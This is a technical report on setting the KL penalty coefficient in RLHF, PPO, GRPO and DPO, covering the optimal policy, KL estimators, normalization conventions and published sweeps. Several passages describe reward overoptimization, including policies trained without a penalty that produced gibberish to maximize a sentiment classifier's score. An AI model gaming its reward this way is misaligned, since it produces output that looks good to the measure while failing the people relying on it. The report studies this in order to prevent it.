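# Choosing the strength of the KL penalty in preference fine-tuning

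## What does the KL coefficient control?

The KL coefficient, written β, sets the strength of a penalty that standard preference fine-tuning methods use to hold the model near the version it started from. Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two responses is better. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller collection of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Comparisons are useful because they are easier for people than writing. Someone who could not write a good summary of a rambling forum post can often tell which of two summaries is better.

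### From preference pairs to a policy

Preference fine-tuning starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that an annotator (a person or an AI model) chose and one that the annotator rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which annotators prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to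 a prompt changes no predicted preference, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the system that chooses actions is called the policy. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

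PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate, partway through a response, what score to expect. It makes tokens (word fragments) more likely when they led to a better result than the estimate, and the others less likely. It also clips each update so that one batch of responses cannot change the policy by much. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the network's estimate with the average score of a group of responses sampled from the same prompt. It compares each response's score with that average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation.

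The KL penalty is based on how far the policy has moved in total from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of a model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model that the run started from. This differs from PPO's clipping, which limits how far a single step can move the policy from where it was just before. Even with clipping, many small steps can take the policy far from the reference model.

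### The penalty, and why it is there

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the definition as a sum, which for a prompt x, a policy π and a reference model π_ref becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so real runs estimate the divergence from samples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. At 3 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 20 (e³) times as probable under the policy as under the reference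 model.

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it increases much more when the policy writes things the reference model almost never would than when it stops writing some of the things the reference model would have written. For example, a policy that always gives one answer has a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats if the reference model gave that answer 70 percent of the time, but 3 nats if the reference model gave it 5 percent of the time.

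RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The form goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They took the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They subtracted β·log(π/π_ref) from each response's score and used PPO to maximize the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

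Ziegler and colleagues stated three reasons for the penalty. One is that it acts as an entropy bonus, that is, a reward for keeping the output varied. A line of algebra shows how:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)].$$

H is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The other term is high when the policy generates text that has high probability under the reference model.

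They also wanted to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from comparisons between a limited stock of responses, often the reference model's own, and its scores for very different text are extrapolation. (Push far enough and the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is reward overoptimization.)

The remaining reason applied to the style tasks, where annotators judged only style, such as how happy a continuation was. The team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made the penalty part of the task's definition.

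Ziegler and colleagues trained one model against an automatic sentiment classifier with no KL penalty, and another with only an entropy bonus in its place. Both reached an average score equivalent to 99.97 percent positive on the classifier, but both wrote gibberish, strings of words like "easily" and "instantly". The entropy term in the formula above was therefore not enough to prevent gibberish on its own, and most of the protection seems to come from the reference model's log-probability.

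The KL penalty keeps text readable whether or not the reward favours good text. In the same project, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that preserved the pull towards natural language. With the reward reversed, the model wrote fluent but sexually explicit continuations of innocent openings.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

The objective has an exact solution, and most of what β means follows from it. Fix a prompt and define

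$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z is only the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Following the derivation that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in their appendix, put the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

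The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β), is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short of the maximum value by exactly β·KL(π‖π*).

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this formula to earlier work in control theory and in statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution. He remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. He also proves that π* has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all policies with the same average reward. Varying β therefore traces out the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and average reward.

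Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-reward response is the least likely. At β = 1 the weights are 0.70·e⁰ = 0.70, 0.25·e¹ ≈ 0.68 and 0.05·e² ≈ 0.37. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

| β | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 2) | Average reward | KL (nats) |
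|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

Each further nat buys less. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds 0.57 of reward for 0.85 nats, or about 0.67 per nat; going on to β = 0.1 yields about 0.33 per nat. These rates lie between the two values of β in each case, and that is no coincidence. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives how the KL of such a reweighted policy changes with the strength of the weighting, and combining its formula with the matching one for the average reward shows that, at the optimum, one more nat buys exactly β more reward. **β is a price: the amount of reward per nat below which further movement is not worth it.**

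The last row shows how sharply a small β concentrates the policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the top response's share. (The paper considers whole strategies for solving a problem, but the algebra is the same.) If that response has reference probability p and its reward exceeds every other response's by at least g, its share is at least p/(p + (1 − p)·e^(−g/β)). With p = 0.05 and g = 1, any β below about 0.13 gives it at least 99 percent. If p is only one in a million, a β of 0.054 is still small enough, so a small β can concentrate the policy on a response that the reference model rarely produces.

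Response 1 went from 70 percent to three in a hundred million, so people who sample from that policy will almost never see it. Its probability is still positive, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves it must be at the optimum for every option with positive probability under the reference model. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse, which is right only in the formal sense that none of these probabilities reaches zero.

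### A coefficient without a reward scale

Reward and coefficient enter the optimum only through the ratio r/β. Multiply every reward by a constant c and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

which has the same maximizer as the original reward with coefficient β/c. If the three rewards above were 0, 10 and 20, then β = 1 would give the bottom row of the table. Adding a constant, by contrast, changes nothing, since it cancels in Z.

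How strong a penalty β = 0.1 is depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues set that scale by normalizing the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. Without normalization, a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry has a natural unit, in which a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent predicted chance of being preferred. The spread of its rewards then depends on how decisively the training data separates good responses from bad.

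*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) both use β for the quantity written as 1/β in this report, so a larger β in those papers means a weaker penalty.

### Normally distributed rewards

How far should a given β move the policy? A rough answer comes from assuming that, for a given prompt, the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard formula for the average of an exponentiated normal variable gives

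$$\log Z = \frac{m}{\beta} + \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

Multiplying a normal density by e^(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal density, with the same spread and its mean moved up to m + s²/β. The gain in average reward is therefore s²/β. For the divergence, take the logarithm of π*/π_ref, which is r/β − log Z, and average it under π*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\rm ref}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(m+\frac{s^2}{\beta}\Big) - \frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

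*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) proves that the KL is half the reward variance when β = 1. It takes the divergence in the opposite direction, but for two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL is the same in both directions.

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. The gain therefore grows only with the square root of the KL, and equals s·√(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no algorithm can achieve a larger gain at the same KL when the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

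With s = 1, a coefficient of 0.25 implies a gain of 4 standard deviations at 8 nats, which sounds plausible. But Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For these values, the formulas give gains of 10 and 33 standard deviations, at 50 and 556 nats. (They normalized rewards over all prompts together, so s, the spread within one prompt, was probably somewhat below 1 and the true figures lower.) A normal distribution produces a value 10 standard deviations above its mean about once in 10²³ draws. No reward model has been trained on anything that extreme, and there is no reason to expect its scores to stay normal so far out. At small coefficients, the formulas are best used to estimate how gain and KL scale with the coefficient, not to predict their absolute values.

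### Real runs stop short

Those numbers are also unreliable because real runs stop before they reach the optimum, probably long before at small coefficients. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their sentiment experiment, where they knew the reward function. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by e^(r/β) to estimate the best reward available at each KL. After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still clearly below that estimate. More training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large KL because too few of the reference model's samples had high enough rewards.

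Rafailov and colleagues found something similar on movie reviews. PPO earned less reward than their own method at a given KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward, so it cannot have achieved the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL.

Part of the shortfall comes from the gradients, which determine how the algorithm changes the network. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the policy's responses all have about the same reward after the penalty. At π*, every response has the same penalized reward, β·log Z, so training slows as the policy approaches π*. Training can also slow far from π* if the reward model barely distinguishes the responses that the policy writes.

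The derivation allows any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards are 0 or 1 and β is small, the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, and training drifts towards policies that repeat a few acceptable outputs. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, lowering β past some point reduces the variety of outputs instead of making the policy follow the reward more closely.

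Two runs with the same optimum can also end differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, where the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. Each round multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of e^(r/β), so the optimum after k rounds is the same as that of a single run with coefficient β/k. In the experiments, the reward model's scores behaved as this predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The coefficient determines the policy an ideal, endless run would reach, but it does not by itself determine the path a finite run takes toward it.

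### The same β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. It comes from reading the optimum backwards. Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

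Every policy is thus the optimum for some reward. The awkward term is Z, which nobody can compute, since it sums over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. Write y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one and π_θ for the policy in training, and define the preference margin

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

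This is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The reward difference is βΔ, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(βΔ), and the usual way of fitting such a model, making the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta).$$

The loss no longer contains a KL penalty. β appears only as the factor that multiplies the margin, and the loss measures how far the policy has moved only on the two responses in the pair.

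The reward has a fixed unit here because the Bradley–Terry model ties it to the odds of a choice. If annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability p, the best-fitting margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β. For a 75 percent preference, that is 11 nats at β = 0.1, which Rafailov and colleagues used by default, and 2.2 nats at β = 0.5, which they used for Reddit summaries. With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference model to express the same preference. In this sense, *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes low values as aggressive and high values as conservative.

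The gradient shows the same effect during training. Each pair pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with weight β·σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the margin. At the start Δ is zero and the weight is β/2, so a larger β gives a larger initial push, but the push shrinks faster as the margin grows. At a margin of 20 nats, a pair keeps 24 percent of its initial weight with β = 0.1 and about 0.01 percent with β = 0.5.

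## Why can the same coefficient mean different strengths?

Two training runs can both use β = 0.1 and still differ by a factor of a hundred or more in how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. This is because implementations differ in how they estimate the KL from samples, where they apply the penalty, whether they sum or average it over tokens, and how they scale the reward.

### Three estimators

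A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so programs usually estimate the KL one token at a time. For a token that the policy has generated, let ρ = π_ref/π_θ, its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post from which later papers take their notation, compares three estimators:

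$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

k1 applies the definition of KL to a single sample. Its average is right, but it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. The average of ρ under the policy is 1, so the extra term changes nothing on average while cancelling much of the noise, and k3 is never negative either.

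Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2 percent at that KL but 25 percent at a true KL of 0.5. He concluded that k3 looked strictly better. However, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that k3 is unbiased only if the policy can produce everything the reference model can. For example, if the policy is uniform from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform from 0 to 2, the true KL is 0.69 nats but k3 averages 0.19.

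Here is the arithmetic for one position in a text, with a vocabulary of two tokens.

| | Policy | Reference | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Token B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

The true KL is 0.193 nats, which k1 and k3 match.

### A right value can give a wrong gradient

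Training changes the policy through the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right value can have the wrong gradient. The gradient depends largely on whether the program puts the penalty in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the penalty is a fixed number subtracted from the response's score, and reinforcement learning then makes heavily penalized tokens less likely. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the program differentiates it directly. PPO usually has k1 in the reward, and GRPO usually has k3 in the loss.

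Either way, the result is a multiplier times ∇log π_θ, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. For a single choice like the one in the table, the correct multiplier is −log ρ, which is k1. In the reward, the multiplier is the estimator's value, so k1 is correct there. In the loss, the multiplier is the estimator's derivative with respect to log π_θ, which is 1 for k1, −log ρ for k2 and 1 − ρ for k3. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

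The next table applies these multipliers to the two-token example. The gradient is with respect to token A's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. The policy overuses A, so a working penalty has a positive gradient, which makes training lower A's score. The last column reports results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

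| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 (correct) | stable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.22 (correct) | not tried |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | partial or complete collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 for every token, so the reference model has no influence on the penalty's pushes. These pushes cancel on average because probabilities must sum to one, so the penalty has no average effect, whatever its coefficient. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way with β = 0.5, and its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty.

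With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction in this example. Token B has the larger k3, so the penalty makes B rarer, although the policy already produces it too rarely. The direction is right for some other probabilities, but a penalty that sometimes pushes the policy away from the reference model could plausibly explain the collapses, which Shah and colleagues saw at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1.

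k3 in the loss does pull towards the reference model, but with a different strength. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the KL taken in the opposite direction, token by token. Suppose that the policy gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001. The correct multiplier is log 900, or 6.8, while 1 − ρ is just under 1, so the penalty on that token is about seven times too weak. Liu and colleagues expect this mostly late in training, when the policy has moved far towards a few favoured outputs. In their own comparison at β = 0.5, k2 in the loss held the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did.

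Shah and colleagues also found that k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain, while Llama's were 16 and 4 percent. Because the two penalties differ in strength at the same β, I would not attribute all of the improvement to the correct gradient.

Both recommendations also simplify by treating a whole response as one choice. Real programs compute the loss token by token, and each token affects which tokens follow. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a token-by-token penalty in the loss leaves out this effect, whichever estimator it uses. Putting k1 in the reward includes this effect, because the penalties on later tokens count against the earlier tokens that led to them.

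### What GRPO's normalization does to β

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward after the group normalization. If the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before that step, the spread of the penalties enters the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, Yao and colleagues give the variance of the penalized reward as

$$p(1-p) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, D) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D),$$

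where D is the response's total log-ratio. Take p = 0.5, β = 0.1 and a D that varies between responses with a standard deviation of 10 nats, unrelated to the reward. The variance rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Before, a correct response's advantage was 2 higher than a wrong one's. Now the difference averages 0.9, and four fifths of the variation in advantages comes from the penalty. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, keep the KL in the loss because a penalty in the reward inflates variance. The covariance term can work the other way, though: if rewarded responses also have higher log-ratios, a small β lowers the variance.

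Yao and colleagues found that GRPO with the KL in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they trained. Shah and colleagues saw no such collapse with k1 in the reward, but their algorithms subtract a group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and their models' responses were shorter. The division is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than the placement of the KL alone.

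The division also matters when the penalty is in the loss. It rescales the reward but not the KL, so in units of the original reward the coefficient is β·s, where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With β = 0.04, a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time has s = 0.5 and an effective coefficient of 0.02. At a success rate of 99 percent, s is about 0.1 and the effective coefficient is about 0.004. Doubling every reward, which is equivalent to halving β in the plain objective, has no effect here.

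Liu and colleagues advise combining the reward and the penalty before normalizing, so that β still sets how much reward offsets one unit of KL. Yao and colleagues advise adding the penalty after normalizing. They disagree because they start from different objectives. Liu and colleagues want to maximize average reward minus β times the KL, while Yao and colleagues treat the normalization as part of the objective. For 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the probability of getting a reward of 1. If the penalty is normalized too, its weight relative to that objective is no longer constant.

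### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

In the other direction, k3's multiplier has no limit. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, then ρ = 500 and the multiplier 1 − ρ is −499, while the correct value is −6.2. A policy would generate such a token only once in a thousand times. But training systems usually generate a large batch of responses and split it into several updates, so the policy has changed by the later updates. A token that had probability 0.1 when it was generated may now have probability 0.001, and the batch then contains it a hundred times as often as the current policy would generate it.

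DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that very large weights on such tokens produce noisy updates, which accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and make training unstable. PPO and GRPO correct the reward term for stale samples by multiplying it by w = π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. A penalty in the reward gets this weight automatically, but the usual KL term in the loss does not. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that GRPO's gradient is biased on stale samples.

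DeepSeek-AI multiplied k3 by w. Since w also depends on the policy, the derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\,\big[k_3 + (1-\rho)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = w\,(-\log\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The terms in ρ cancel and leave the correct multiplier, weighted for staleness. For the token above, w is 0.01 and the multiplier changes from −499 to −0.062. The terms also cancel on fresh samples, where w equals 1, so the change removes the bias that k3 in the loss has there too. The cancellation requires differentiating through w; treating w as a constant would give −4.99 for the token above.

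The correction still works token by token, so it still omits the effect on later tokens. DeepSeek-AI introduced it alongside several other stabilizing measures, so its own contribution is hard to judge. Anyone who adopts the correction should retune β, because the correction strengthens the penalty on tokens the policy overuses and weakens it on tokens the policy underuses.

### Adding up or averaging over tokens

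If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token response, the total drift is 10 nats. With β = 0.1, a program that sums the drift over tokens subtracts 1 from the reward, while a program that averages it subtracts 0.005. The averaging program would need β = 20 to apply the same penalty.

Summing the per-token KL over a response gives a penalty larger than averaging it by a factor equal to the response length. That factor is 1,000 for 1,000-token responses, but no single factor works when lengths vary. Averaging also gives the same total drift a smaller penalty in a longer response, so a policy can lower its penalty by adding tokens to which it and the reference model assign similar probabilities.

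GRPO's β acts as a coefficient on KL summed over the response, even where the training log shows KL as an average per token. The formula divides by the response's length, but it divides both the reward term and the KL term, and every token is given the advantage of the whole response. For a response of a given length, the balance between reward and KL is therefore the same as if both were summed over its tokens.

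DPO has the same two conventions. The ordinary preference margin Δ adds up log-ratios over whole responses. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$\Delta_{\rm norm} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If both responses have 200 tokens, length normalization turns Δ into Δ/200, so β = 20 gives the same loss as ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 for *Tulu 3*, a family of openly documented models. For 200-token responses, this is equivalent to β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO, a quarter of Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1, even though the coefficient itself is fifty times larger than that default.

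When the two responses differ in length, normalization changes more than the scale of the margin. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and a log-ratio of 30 nats, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats. The ordinary margin is 20 nats, so at β = 0.1 the model already gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88 percent. The normalized margin is zero because both responses average 0.1 nats per token, so the pair keeps the same weight in the gradient as at the start of training.

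Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and removed the reference model. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where γ is a target lead for the chosen response. They mostly used β between 2 and 2.5. At 200 tokens, β = 2 puts a weight of 0.01 on each nat of a response's log-probability. SimPO's β is large because it multiplies an average, and it cannot express a distance from a reference model, since the loss contains none. It sets only how sharply the loss responds to differences in average log-probability.

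### Other ways of writing the objective

In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) maximized (1 − β)·r − β·KL, so raising β also lowers the weight on the reward. Dividing by 1 − β leaves the optimum unchanged and gives the usual objective, r − c·KL, with c = β/(1 − β). A β of 0.05 corresponds to a c of 0.053, which is nearly the same, but a β of 0.5 corresponds to 1 and 0.9 to 9.

The inverse coefficient also appears under other letters. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) multiplies the KL by 1/γ, so γ = 10 there means β = 0.1. This γ is unrelated to SimPO's. The paper also studies the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. No fixed factor converts one KL to the other, because a policy that never gives one of the reference model's answers has an infinite forward KL, even if its usual KL is small.

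### What to report

Simple arithmetic can remove the differences of scale. This table converts each convention to the coefficient in r − β·KL, with the KL summed over the response, or to the β of ordinary DPO.

| Reported convention | Equivalent coefficient | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL averaged over tokens, reward left whole | β/T | response length T |
| Reward divided by s, KL not divided | β·s | standard deviation s |
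| (1 − β)·r − β·KL | β/(1 − β) | nothing |
| KL multiplied by 1/γ | 1/γ | nothing |
| Length-normalized DPO, responses of equal length | β/T | response length T |

For reinforcement learning, a usable report therefore includes the formula of the objective, the typical response length, the spread of the rewards, any reward normalization, and whether the penalty is added before or after that normalization. It also specifies the estimator, whether it is used in the reward or the loss, and any weighting for stale samples. These last three choices have no conversion factor because their effect changes with ρ during training. For DPO, the report should include whether the loss normalizes by length and the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

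The achieved KL, in total nats per response, is also worth reporting. Summing k1 over each response's tokens and averaging the sums over fresh responses from the final policy gives an unbiased estimate, whichever penalty the run used in training.

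## How much do RLHF results change with the coefficient?

Published sweeps show that a coefficient can be too large or too small, but the effect of a moderate change varies between them. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 worked about equally well. In an academic project that fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, halving the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 eliminated nine tenths of the reward gain over training with no penalty (β = 0).

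### Too strong a penalty

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 with PPO and a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They asked people to rate the outputs of models trained with different values of the KL coefficient β. The ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

Training fails at β = 2 because each nat of movement away from the reference model must raise the reward by at least 2 points to offset the penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 2 points means that annotators prefer a response 88 percent of the time, and few changes improve responses that much. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 2 is only 0.125 nats from the reference model.

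At β = 0.02, the same formula gives 1,250 nats. The run therefore probably stopped far short of the optimum, and the penalty only slowed the policy's drift during the 256,000 training episodes. If so, the best coefficient depends on the length of training, and a longer run might need a larger one.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent forgetting. Their fine-tuned models had become worse at the reading comprehension benchmarks SQuAD and DROP. They raised β as far as 2, 100 times their default, and measured the KL from the original pretrained model instead of the supervised fine-tuned one. The declines in scores remained, and the reward fell sharply.

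For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, most of the loss on SQuAD came before reinforcement learning. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained model scored 58.9, the supervised fine-tuned model 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1. A penalty towards the supervised fine-tuned model could not have recovered what that model had already lost. A penalty towards the pretrained model could have, but training computes the KL only on responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' instructions, so the penalty does not directly restrain how the model answers a reading comprehension test. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked much better, bringing the score back to 58.3.

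### Two ways to fail with a weak penalty

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, published the most detailed table of results. They tuned PPO on LLaMA-7B as a baseline for the alternative they were developing, then varied only the coefficient and averaged the scores of 400 responses from the end of each run. The scores came from a second reward model trained on a separate half of the preference data.

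| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

Lowering the coefficient below 0.2 reduced the average reward, although in theory a weaker penalty should increase it, at least on the reward model used in training. Overoptimization is an unlikely explanation, because the two reward models usually gave similar scores to the same response. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training. Across their hyperparameter sweeps, 37 percent of PPO runs diverged and only 15 percent increased the reward.

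The table shows only roughly which β is best. Individual scores from their PPO model had a standard deviation of 1.76 on test prompts, so an average of 400 scores has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.12. The drop of 0.92 between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 is far too large to be sampling noise. But β = 0.2 beats β = 0.25 by less than two standard errors, and the scores from β = 0.25 to β = 0.4 are indistinguishable. Differences between random seeds would add uncertainty.

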